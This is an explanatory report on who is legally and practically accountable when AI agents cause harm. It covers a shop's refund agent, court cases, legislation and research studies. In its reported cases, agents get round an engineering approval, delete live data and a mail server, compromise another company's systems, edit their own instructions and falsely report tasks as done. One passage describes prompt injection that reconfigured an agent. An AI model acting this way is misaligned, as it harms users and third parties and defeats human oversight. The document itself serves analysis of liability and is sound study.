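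A cap of $200 per refund might not have blocked any of the refunds, which averaged $125. A cap of $500 a day would have stopped the agent after about four customers. An instruction to ask a person about anything the policy doesn't cover might have stopped it at the first customer, if the model had followed the instruction and somebody had been at work that Saturday.

The tool's log records each payment, and the messages show what prompted it. The settings may show that the owner switched on the refund tool at 3.40 p.m. on Thursday, but they won't show who left a field blank. The saved note is probably the most useful record, because it shows how one generous refund became 40. If the owner deletes it to stop the refunds, she should copy it first.

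## In law, who answers for an agent: its developer, its deployer or its user?

The shop's agent refunded $5,000 in a weekend after the owner told it to keep customers happy and left its refund limit blank. If the shop absorbs the loss, no court needs to be involved. But if the shop wants the agent's supplier to pay, or if the agent harmed somebody who isn't a customer, a court may have to decide which of the people behind the agent owes money, and to whom.

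An agent can't owe anything, because it isn't a legal person, meaning an individual or a body such as a company that can own property and be sued. The Singapore regulator IMDA and the UKJT, the expert group on English law, both start from this premise. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an American law firm's guide, adds that nobody can fine or jail an agent. Lawyers disagree about which person or company should answer in its place, partly because different kinds of claim depend on different things people did when setting up the agent.

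### Contract, negligence, agency and product liability

Two companies can agree in advance who will pay if an agent goes wrong. According to Freshfields, the UKJT expects contracts to be the main way companies in an AI supply chain divide liability. A configuration decision then matters because of what a company promised about it. If the supplier had promised the shop that the refund tool wouldn't run without a limit, it would breach the contract by letting the tool run with the field blank. A contract can also let a company undo an agent's mistakes. IMDA suggests that a company whose agents buy goods all week, but whose staff review the purchases only weekly, could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within that week.

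Usually, though, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Suppose the shop's agent, while looking for 40 late parcels, sends so many requests to a small parcel-tracking website that the site crashes and loses a day's income. The site's owner has no contract with the shop, the supplier or the model's developer, so she would probably have to sue for negligence.

She would need to show that the company she sued owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Her main evidence of carelessness is likely to be how the supplier and the shop configured the agent. For example, the supplier may have set no limit on how many requests it could send, and the shop may have let it run all weekend with nobody watching. IMDA's working group generally agreed that a company falls short if it puts too few safeguards on whatever it controls, but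 found it hard to say how many are enough. In England she may also find it difficult to establish a duty of care because, like the Patchetts, she lost only money.

Agency law uses the word "agent" in a much older sense, to mean a person who acts on behalf of another. A human agent has actual authority to do what her employer has told her she may do, and apparent authority to do what her employer has led outsiders to believe she may do. For example, a shop might tell a clerk never to refund more than $200, then put her in charge of the refund counter. If she agrees to refund $350 to a customer who doesn't know about the limit, the shop will probably have to pay, because it made her appear authorized to decide.

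The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it rather than as an agent, so it doesn't apply these rules directly to software. If it did, the AI agent's instructions would define its actual authority, and the way the shop presents it to customers would define its apparent authority. Dickinson Wright points out that treating software as an instrument tends to hurt companies. An employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of her own, but a company can't use that defence for its tools. IMDA's group briefly considered using agency rules to attribute an AI agent's acts to the company that authorised them, then concentrated on contract and negligence instead.

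Under product liability, a dangerous default might count as a defect in the supplier's product even if nobody was careless. A setting that the shop changed after delivery would be harder to call a defect. This kind of claim often isn't available for software. Freshfields reports that the UKJT expects the English legislation to apply mainly where AI is part of a physical product, and IMDA describes Singapore's rules as too narrow to cover losses from AI. Dickinson Wright cites a US case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go ahead.

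### What each company controls

IMDA's group identified seven kinds of actor who might be liable for an agent's mistake or suffer a loss from it, and an annex lists what each one controls. The group calls the annex a working document rather than a final position. It included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as academics, officials and lawyers in private practice.

| Actor | What it controls | What it doesn't control | A mistake it could make |
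|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in safeguards and permitted uses | How others adapt, instruct and use the model | Training on biased or incorrect data |
| Tool provider | How the tool works, who can use it and how often | When the agent uses the tool, and for what | Granting more access than a task needs |
| Platform provider | Terms of use, security, and the apps and models it hosts | What customers build, and how they use it | Hosting a harmful model |
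| System provider | The agent's design, general instructions, tools and approval features | How far the deployer relies on it, and the quality of the deployer's data | A flaw in the design |
| Deployer | Permissions, extra instructions and safeguards, and arrangements for human oversight | Design flaws, and failures in other companies' tools | Using the agent for the wrong job, or failing to test and monitor it |
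| User | The task, its context, and approvals at set points | Design flaws, and failures in other companies' tools | Accepting a result without a required check |
| Affected person | Very little, beyond challenging a decision or seeking compensation | All the decisions above | Giving wrong information to an organisation that uses an agent |

The annex adds two actors, the supplier and the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates an agent's steps and tools. A small business might hire another company to run this layer, and that company could set the agent's permissions too broadly without the business noticing.

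Members disagreed about how much to expect from model developers. Some would limit developers' duties to general risks, such as leaking data or inventing facts, because developers can't anticipate every use of a model. Others thought that developers were responsible for building in strong safeguards and telling other companies about the remaining risks, because they control the model.

Control doesn't establish a duty to strangers, either. If a system provider owed a duty to everyone its agent might affect, it would owe one to practically the whole world, and courts try to avoid duties that broad. One argument for a duty is that providers intend people to use their products widely and are often expected to fix security weaknesses. The UKJT seems somewhat sympathetic to this argument. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it thinks software updates could support a finding that an application's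 developer had taken on a duty of care.

### The difficulty of proving fault

A court might struggle to divide the blame between the user who wrote a vague instruction and the supplier whose software responded to it oddly. That could be true even if everyone knew exactly what had happened, and claimants usually know much less.

A claimant who can afford an expert can have an agent's ordinary program code examined if the company hands it over. The model is harder to examine because its behaviour depends on its training data. IMDA's paper points out that no definitive number of examples makes a model "properly" trained, and that it is similarly hard to say how varied the examples must be or to check that people labelled them correctly. It describes finding out what went wrong as a near "impossibility".

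The agent may have written out its reasoning as it worked, but that explanation, like the PocketOS agent's apology, may not reflect what led to the action. A company that relied on it in court would need other evidence that it was accurate.

Other members of the group thought courts could handle such cases under the common law. Courts already reduce damages when claimants were partly at fault, and divide them among defendants when several were careless. Claimants have trouble getting evidence in many other fields too.

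How serious the problem is probably depends on whom the claimant sues. The tracking website's owner could show that a limit would have stopped the requests by comparing the agent's settings with its log, without knowing why the model sent so many. To win against the model's developer, she would have to show that better training or testing would have prevented the requests, which would require evidence about the model itself. Claimants may therefore sue the deployer or the supplier simply because their mistakes are easier to prove.

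The group suggested simpler and faster procedures for consumers, duties to keep records, and presumptions that would require a company to disprove a link between its conduct and the harm.

### Acts that nobody asked for

One member described an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering was supposed to approve the change but was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the approval and released the fix. A court would have to decide whether it matters that the company had a safeguard and hadn't expected the agent to avoid it.

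An agent's unexpected behaviour often wouldn't defeat a negligence claim, because a defendant generally has to have been able to foresee the type of harm but not how it came about. IMDA's example is a trading agent that loses money by stealing from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might cause financial losses. Some members of the group argued that everybody now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted the risk. That argument goes too far if it makes every conceivable harm foreseeable, and the group thought claimants would still have to identify a particular type of harm.

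The UKJT reached a fairly firm view on English law. According to Freshfields, its reasoning begins with the "but for" test, which is whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's act or omission. The shop's failure to set a daily cap meets this test, because a cap would have prevented most of the $5,000 loss. But someone else's later act can break the causal link. For example, a knife manufacturer presumably knows some people will misuse its knives, but it isn't generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal made an independent decision.

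An agent's choice to delete a database also looks a bit like an independent decision. Mishcon de Reya, discussing the UKJT's draft, said that if such acts did break the connection, the company that created the AI might not be liable for the harm. The database's owner might then have nobody to sue, whereas the stabbing victim could still sue the criminal.

The UKJT's final statement says that a developer or deployer, or both, is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT as saying that a lot will depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how closely anyone supervised it or should have done. A user who ignored warnings, or didn't step in when errors first appeared,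 may receive less compensation.

The exception depends on how broadly a court defines the "kind" of act. PocketOS's founder could hardly have predicted that a coding agent would find a token in an unrelated file and use it to delete a storage volume. But anyone who had read about Replit nine months earlier knew that coding agents sometimes delete live data. If courts use the broader description, the exception will cover fewer cases after each widely reported accident.

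The UKJT's phrase "developer or deployer" also leaves open how the two would divide liability. Elsewhere, according to Freshfields, the UKJT considers careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications more likely to be liable than companies that train general-purpose models, at least when somebody has put the model to an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. On this view, the supplier of the shop's refund agent is more likely to be liable than the company that trained its model.

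### Blaming the AI in California

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still raise other defences, such as that their own conduct didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault.

The ban would have blocked the argument that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making about its chatbot. It may change less when an agent has done something bizarre, because the company's lawyers will presumably call the act unforeseeable instead of autonomous. The statute also doesn't say who should pay when a developer, a modifier and a user were all involved.

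A federal case in California, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns a company that supplies AI rather than one that uses it. Derek Mobley says that employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Although Workday wasn't the employer, the court allowed him in 2024 to pursue the claim that it was liable as the employers' agent, a legal term that here refers to the company rather than its software.

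The judge gave weight to Mobley's claim that the software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, instead of just applying the employers' criteria. On this reasoning, a company whose software lets an employer tick a box to reject everyone without a driving licence would be less exposed to liability than one whose model ranks the applicants. The ruling only lets the case continue, so Mobley still has to prove his claims. But it suggests that a supplier can become legally responsible alongside its customer when the customer hands over decisions to the supplier's model.

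### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 an American appeals court considered whether a user or a vendor performs the acts of an AI agent. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it didn't allow this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

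Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from using Amazon's site, but other court orders kept the ban from taking effect while Perplexity appealed.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the ban. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026), the court took the CFAA to cover access by a person and considered the assistant "a tool, not a person". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

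The court based this partly on how Perplexity had built the product. The assistant sent information from the screen to Perplexity through the user's device and received instructions back the same way. Perplexity's servers didn't connect directly to Amazon's. A company that ran the browser on its own servers might therefore get a different ruling, even if its customers noticed no difference.

The ruling doesn't go as far as making the user answerable for the agent. It concerns a temporary ban, and Amazon can still pursue its lawsuit, including claims that don't rely on the hacking laws. The appeals court also didn't find that Perplexity's users had done anything wrong. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September. One of the judges, John Hinderaker, noted that Congress hadn't designed the 1986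 Act for AI agents.

Liability would be harder to assign if the agent had broken into an account that the user had no right to open. If the vendor hasn't "accessed" anything, the claimant might have to pursue the user. But Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and a user who asked for a cheap kettle didn't intend a break-in.

The question is different when a developer runs its own agent. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit organisation, has sued OpenAI under the same Californian hacking law that Amazon used. Treating AI as a tool may help the non-profit, because OpenAI had no customer it could blame as the tool's user. The non-profit would still face the problem of intent. Florida's attorney general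 has also sued OpenAI, as well as its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

### Proposals in Congress

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US bill that hasn't become law, would address the problem of intent. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill would expose both operators and developers to criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents.

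MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would set different tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop either of them.

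Recklessness is normally a state of mind, so it's odd to attribute it to software. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead applies it to how companies design agents and how users deploy them. Under his description, a careful company would have a defence if its agent did something outrageous, but a court that looked only at the agent's behaviour might not accept that defence.

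The legal test for developers is roughly whether they configured the agent responsibly, given what they knew about it. A developer whose own tests had shown that a model was good at breaking into computers would struggle to deny having had reason to know of the risk.

Other bills in Congress would assign responsibility differently. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposal of June 2025 would do nearly the opposite, The Independent reported. It would protect developers from liability for their systems'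 mistakes if they disclosed how the systems worked, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used AI would remain liable for errors in their work.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, and a deployer is whoever uses the system in their work. Someone who uses an agent purely for personal purposes is neither. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall on the provider, which must manage risks, document the system and build in record-keeping, among other things. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee them.

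Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, or if it changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses, so if the shop told a general-purpose office agent to choose between job applicants, it could acquire the provider's duties just by writing that instruction. The original provider would generally have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

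The AI Act is enforced mainly by regulators, who can impose fines. It doesn't give the rejected applicant a general right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend mostly on each country's own law.

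The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer can be liable even for a defect that appears later, for instance because of an update, while the product is still under its control. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

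The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

However, the directive covers only some of the harm that agents cause. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Companies can't claim, and neither can someone who has lost only money. Under the directive, PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its deleted bookings even if it had been a European company, and the owner of the tracking website couldn't have recovered her lost income. Someone whose personal agent wiped her family photographs might have a good case.

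### Does more autonomy mean more responsibility for developers?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, compares AI agents with self-driving cars. Under British legislation, the person in the driver's seat isn't criminally liable for how a car drives while it is driving itself, and the company behind the technology can be held responsible instead. After an accident, an insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

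Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, liability begins to move towards developers and the companies that build products on their models. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with very little human involvement, so the developers and providers bear more of the liability. The argument is that users shouldn't have to answer for what they can no longer control.

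Pinsent Masons reads the UKJT similarly, as saying that a developer is more likely to be liable for an AI system that can do more without human input. But the passage it quotes also names deployers, and makes liability depend heavily on supervision, which is usually the deployer's job.

The comparison with cars is also weak because someone who buys a self-driving car can't decide how much of the road it monitors, whereas the shop can connect its agent to a bank account, give it a vague goal and switch off every approval. The shop's own decisions would then reduce its control over each refund. If responsibility moved to the developer whenever autonomy rose, the shop could reduce its liability by supervising the agent less. Some members of IMDA's group similarly feared that strict liability would discourage users from being careful.

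Interface's argument is much stronger when a vendor sells an agent that runs with broad access and gives customers no practical way to limit it, leaving them with about as much control as a passenger. It would make more sense to base liability on who chose the level of autonomy than on the level itself, although both parties may have contributed. For example, a vendor might leave approvals off by default, and a deployer might see the setting and ignore it.

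The insurance arrangement might be easier to borrow than the levels. IMDA's group discussed a system in which one company compensates the victim first and then recovers shares from the others. The tracking website's owner would get her money without having to find out whether the instructions, the refund agent's software or the model was to blame. The companies would still have to work that out, but they are better equipped to do so. Doubtful members said that the harm an agent causes can spread widely and unpredictably, and that strict liability would treat careful companies the same as careless ones. Limits on the amount of liability or the uses it covers might meet some of these objections.

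### The vendor's terms

Companies are already dividing responsibility between themselves in contracts. According to Dickinson Wright, a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. These terms shift liability towards customers, while some legislators are trying to increase developers' liability.

Such terms can be fair, since the customer knows what it wants the agent to do and a low price may reflect the risk it has accepted. A large bank can negotiate better terms or buy insurance, but a small shop will probably have to accept the terms offered and may not know how often the agent goes wrong. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the risk with whoever had the least bargaining power. Its members questioned whether a company should be able to avoid liability for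 an outcome just by warning that it was possible. Some countries, including Singapore, have laws that limit disclaimers, but it is unsettled how far these laws protect users of agents.

The terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, so the owner of the tracking website can still sue the shop, the supplier or the developer, though a disclaimer might affect whether a court finds that a duty of care existed. If she wins against the shop, the shop will want the supplier to contribute. But unless the law limits the disclaimer, the shop may have to pay for a fault in a model that it could neither inspect nor change.

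## Why is it harder to see who decided when a system acts on its own?

A court can order the shop to pay for its agent's mistakes without finding out exactly who caused them, but anyone who wants to prevent the next mistake needs to know more. When the shop's workflow paid out too much, an investigator could trace the payment to the number an employee had typed. An agent's log also shows the payment, but people at several companies may have made the decisions behind it, and some of them may not have noticed that they were deciding anything.

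### Decisions made long before the act

An agent may act weeks after anyone last looked at its settings, whereas a shop assistant who agrees to a refund usually pays it within minutes. OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent with broad access to its user's device, runs its model every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention, even if nobody has sent it a message.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested six OpenClaw agents in a laboratory, giving them email accounts, a chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with the agents and trying to make them fail. In one case, agents turned brief chat requests into background processes with no set end, then reported success. Someone who found such a process a month later would have to search old conversations to learn who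 had requested it, and the requester might have expected it to run for a minute.

The agents could also edit the files that held their own instructions. Knight Capital's old code had been on its servers for nine years, but the regulator could still determine what the code did. An agent may have edited its instructions several times since its owner wrote them, so the current version may not show what the owner decided.

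Gaps this long may happen less often than the technology allows. A person initiated most of what the six agents did. The agents also tended to ask for detailed instructions, and one did so even after being told to act alone. The timers were also faulty for part of the study.

### Many hands, including strangers'

Bovens's problem of many hands is an old one in computing. Helen Nissenbaum described it in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that in the 1980s gave massive overdoses to several patients, some of whom died. The software contained errors, the manufacturer had relied on it in place of the mechanical safety devices on earlier machines, and operators saw so many obscure error messages that they had got used to ignoring them and carrying on. Nissenbaum argued that the person who acts just before the harm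 often isn't the person who made the decision that mattered.

An agent can involve even more people. In the laboratory study, one agent deleted its owner's mail server because somebody else had asked it to keep a secret. The owner didn't know, and the secret was still recoverable afterwards. Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault, without choosing between them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the developers of OpenClaw, and the company that had trained a model that could be persuaded to do this. Including the agent is odd, since elsewhere they use "responsibility" to mean only the accountability of people and institutions.

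In the laboratory, the researchers at least knew who had made the request, but in ordinary use it might come from anyone who can email the agent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell its owner's orders from text in a stranger's message. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection.

One participant used it to configure an agent she didn't own. She got the agent to save a link to a set of rules that she could edit at any time. The agent then passed the link to a second agent without anyone asking it to. The second agent's owner could have checked every setting he had chosen and found nothing wrong.

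These cases show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does, because the researchers had given the agents far more access than a careful company would and were trying to break them. Still, the study shows that the people who write what an agent reads also help configure it, though they are easy to leave out when listing who did.

### Settings that don't show in the conversation

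Even a single developer's decisions can be invisible to the person they affect. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied AI companions, which people treat as friends or partners. Most began as chatbots, but developers now give some long-term memory, timers and tools. Such a companion might search the web while its user is asleep and message her about what it found.

The researchers selected twelve open-source projects from 93 that met their criteria. Four were companions, four were assistants for everyday tasks that used the same mechanisms, one presented itself as both, and three were components for use in other systems. The researchers read each project's code, instructions and default settings to find out what it remembered about the user, how it defined its identity, when it could contact the user, what it did while they were away and what it could do outside the conversation.

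The projects followed the same pattern, in which code gives the model an occasion to act, for example by waking it after a long silence, and the model chooses what to do. A companion called pulse wakes its model and offers it a choice of exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. Even if the model chooses rest, pulse saves a short note about the interval, which the model reads later. An assistant called Sentient uses similar quiet periods to remove duplicates from its records about the user and may revise its profile of her. A pulse user may return to an agent that seems to have spent the time on its own activities, while a Sentient user may find that the assistant treats her differently without explaining why.

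The projects differed most in how firmly anything stopped the model from doing something the user didn't want. The researchers compared what happens before a companion or assistant sends an unrequested message:

| System | What can stop the message | What an unwanted message probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Miru (companion) | Code checks whether the user has been active recently | The developer's check didn't cover the situation |
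| Sentient (assistant) | Code holds notifications during quiet hours | The developer's check didn't cover the situation |
| GAIA (assistant) | An instruction tells the model to stop if a background task started by mistake | The model didn't follow the instruction |
| dylan-heartbeat (companion) | Nothing, unless the model produces a set marker that means "no action" | The system may be working as designed |

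All four messages would look much the same on the user's phone. If one woke her at 3 a.m., she couldn't tell whether to complain about a gap in the code, an unreliable model or a deliberate default.

The effect of refusing is just as unpredictable. If a user declines a game from the companion N.E.K.O, it waits longer before inviting her again. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat an offer the user has declined, which works only if the model follows it. Miru records the user's response in its notes about the relationship, but the researchers found no code that would show her those notes. Similarly, a customer who tells the shop's agent not to email her again can't tell from its polite reply whether anything will now prevent the emails.

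The researchers didn't run any of the systems, so they can describe what the code permits but not how often the models misbehaved. They also chose the twelve projects for contrast, so the sample can't show what is typical. They could study only projects that had published their code, which probably makes the problem look smaller than it is, because most users of commercial products have no code to read.

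### Agents that use somebody else's login

A log normally shows which account did something. That is much less helpful if the account belongs to someone who wasn't there.

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance specialists at large companies and surveyed 370 executives. Both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in finding that companies need more of it. Their interviewees' accounts are still specific enough to be useful.

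According to these accounts, agents inside companies usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. An interviewee who works in healthcare said that when an employee who can see patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who can't, the colleague can get the records by asking the agent.

The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose the assistant manager builds an agent to answer staff questions about orders and connects it using her own login, which also gives access to customers' payment details. A temporary worker asks the agent about a late refund and gets a customer's bank account number in the answer. The log shows that the assistant manager's account opened the customer's payment details on a day when she was on holiday. The decision that mattered was hers, to connect the agent through her own account, but the log makes it look as if she decided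 to open the payment details.

The problem gets worse if she leaves the company and the agent keeps running. Employees at some companies have used tools that need little or no programming to create thousands of agents, often with nobody keeping a list. The interviewees worried about agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to switch them off. They also worried about agents that connect to other companies' agents, which may connect to still others, so the first company may not know who is at the end of the chain.

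Elsayed and Jones report that regulators want the deployer to be responsible, but practitioners find that deployers struggle to oversee every agent they have. That is a good reason not to expect a named manager to have seen each action, but a weaker excuse for the company, which could have limited how many agents its staff created. The survey measured what executives considered important, so it doesn't show how often any of this causes harm. About three-quarters of them rated audit trails of an agent's reasoning and sources as critical or highly critical.

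An account name can also make an owner appear to have ordered something that a stranger wanted. In the laboratory study, people with no authority over an agent sometimes got it to obey them by posing as its owner.

### Approvals that nobody gave much thought to

Requiring a person to approve each action seems to solve much of this problem, because the approval identifies who allowed the action. But users of the most popular agents can often turn approvals off, and many do.

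In 2026 research on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that, as users gain experience, they stop checking each step beforehand and instead watch the work, intervening when something looks wrong.

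That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent. An experienced programmer who stops it at the right moment probably prevents more damage than a beginner who approves every command without understanding it. The figures come from Anthropic's own product and can't show how closely anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

An investigator can find out less about who decided when a system runs commands without asking for approval. If a user approves each command, the log links her to the one that deleted the files, even if she paid little attention. If she switched approvals off in March and the files were deleted in June, the log links her only to that setting. It doesn't show whether she was watching at the time. Her decision in March also covered thousands of commands that didn't exist yet, and it would be strange to say that she decided on each of them.

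Approvals can also be misleading. To show that a human was in charge, the shop can produce the log of the assistant who had to approve 60 refunds an hour. A fairer assessment would consider how long she had for each request, what the screen showed her, and what would have happened if she had refused.

### Goals that leave the awkward part unsaid

People sometimes leave a decision open because it is convenient not to make it explicitly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), which covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

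In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers, so they had a reason to lie. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

- They wrote rules that specified what the machine should report for each roll.
- They chose which examples of other people's reports the machine should learn from.
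- They set a goal on a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they used rules and 12% to 16% when they set a goal. The share who were honest when choosing examples fell between those for rules and goals.

Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to state the lie explicitly. Turning a dial towards profit has the same effect, but lets the person avoid admitting the lie, perhaps even to herself. For an investigator, the rule is good evidence that its author wanted false reports, whereas a dial setting could mean that she was greedy, careless or unsure what the dial did.

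A game with dice and small payments is limited evidence about business, and the machine that followed the dial was much simpler than an AI agent. But in further studies by the same researchers, people gave written instructions to language models or to other people, and the models were far more likely than people to carry out an instruction to cheat as much as possible. An employee who gets a dishonest order may refuse or ask the manager to put it in writing, and either response makes it clearer who decided.

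The owner who told her agent to "keep customers happy" had no dishonest purpose, but she avoided the awkward question of how much of her money a happy customer was worth.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

If the earlier decisions are hard to find, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation and its designers.

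One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, not whether it had closed. The operators thought it had, and made things worse by cutting the emergency cooling water. They made mistakes, but somebody else had decided what the light would show.

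Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had completed a task when it hadn't. A manager who relied on such a report would look careless afterwards, because the log would show that she had read it and done nothing.

One weakness of the idea is that almost anyone can claim to be in a crumple zone. A manager who was told twice that the agent's reports were unreliable, and still didn't check them, could make that claim even though she was at fault. It helps to compare how much blame each person is getting with what they could have changed.

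Workers already deal with a milder version of this problem. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. These were mostly tools for diagnosis, lending and scheduling, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as built on language models. The amount of authority the worker kept varied.

The doctors kept most of the control over their decisions. They could ignore a suggested diagnosis, and they answered for what they decided. The bank staff had very little control. Software approved or refused a loan, and they had to explain the result to the customer. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described two applicants in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other didn't, and he could only tell the second that he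 was sorry and didn't know why.

Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result. In Bovens's terms, the staff faced the forum's questions on behalf of an actor they couldn't question.

In the management group, workers could sometimes depart from the system's recommendation, but doing so was harder than accepting it. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." This makes it hard to say who decided. The director is formally free to choose another candidate, so the records will show that he made the choice. But he may have accepted the software's candidate mainly to avoid an argument with his team.

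Lee and colleagues call the general pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry". Sixteen interviews can't show how widespread it is, and the bankers described frustration more than punishment. Someone who has to apologise for a decision isn't necessarily taking the blame for it. But a customer who is refused a loan sees only the banker, and can't reach whoever set the lending criteria unless the banker can say who that was.

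### Builders who saw the choice as the agent's

The companion study by Feng and colleagues suggests that people can understand how an agent works and still be confused about who decided. In the second half of the study, they interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions by adding memory, timers or tools to general-purpose models. Nine described their companions as romantic partners. Six had never programmed before they started.

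One woman had told her AI companion in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. Later, a timer she had set up woke the companion, and it searched the school's website, which moved her deeply. The interviewer asked whether it made a difference that a program had triggered the search. She said it didn't, because "waking him up was programmed", while what he did next was "something he decided at that moment".

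She described the mechanism accurately. She had set the timer, connected the tools and mentioned the school, and no person had told the model to look the school up. Other participants understood the technology equally well. One said she knew that AI had no consciousness, but that her companion felt more like a being with a soul.

Their feelings also affected how they configured the agents. The woman with the timer worked hard to connect her companion to an email account so that it could write to pen pals without her. She wanted it to have some privacy and liked not having to see its letters. If one of them had revealed a stranger's secrets, she would have been the obvious person to answer for it because she had connected the account, but she might not have known what the letter said. Another participant deleted much of her companion's instructions after it complained that they were too controlling.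 Anyone who later asked who had removed those limits would find her name on the change, though the companion's complaint had prompted it.

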